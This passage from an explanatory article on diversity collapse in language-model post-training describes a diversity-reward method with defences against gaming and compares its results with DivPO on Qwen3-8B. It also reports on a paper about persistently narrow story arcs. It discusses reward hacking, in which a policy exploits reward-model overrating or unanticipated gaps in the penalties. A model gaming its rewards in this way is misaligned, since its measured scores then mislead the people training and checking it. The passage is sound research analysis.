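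*Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) describes a method with explicit defences against such gaming. One policy answers each prompt in six numbered roles. Each answer earns a diversity reward based on its distance in meaning from the nearest other answer, but only if it passes a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to that prompt. Separate penalties discourage excessive length, a change of language and formatting errors. A cap on the quality reward stops one very large score from dominating.

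The method raised Qwen3-8B's diversity on the SBERT measure to 0.482, compared with 0.274 for DivPO. Its average accuracy on general tests, such as school mathematics and factual questions, was seven percentage points higher than DivPO's. These tests don't depend on the reward model, but they don't measure the quality of stories or ideas. The quality threshold does use a reward model, so an answer that the model overrates can still pass, and the penalties cover only exploits that the researchers anticipated. Lamparth and colleagues' work on length suggests that a policy may respond to such corrections by exploiting something else.

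A policy can also become more varied in every way its training measures while staying narrow in others. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper, reports that two such features of stories, the emotional arc and the type of opening, remained narrow even in models trained to preserve diversity. For example, a set of stories could have different characters, settings and wording but all begin with a description of the weather and move from grief to acceptance.

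The paper tentatively attributes the narrow arcs to training that exploits and amplifies preferences implicit in the data, which would make them a form of reward hacking. A simpler possibility is that the narrowness dates from earlier fine-tuning. If a diversity score responds mainly to words and topics, it does little to encourage varied openings or arcs, so the narrowness could persist even if the reward model doesn't favour any particular opening or arc. Measuring the arcs before and after preference training would help to separate these explanations, as would checking whether the reward model scores the common arcs higher than readers do.
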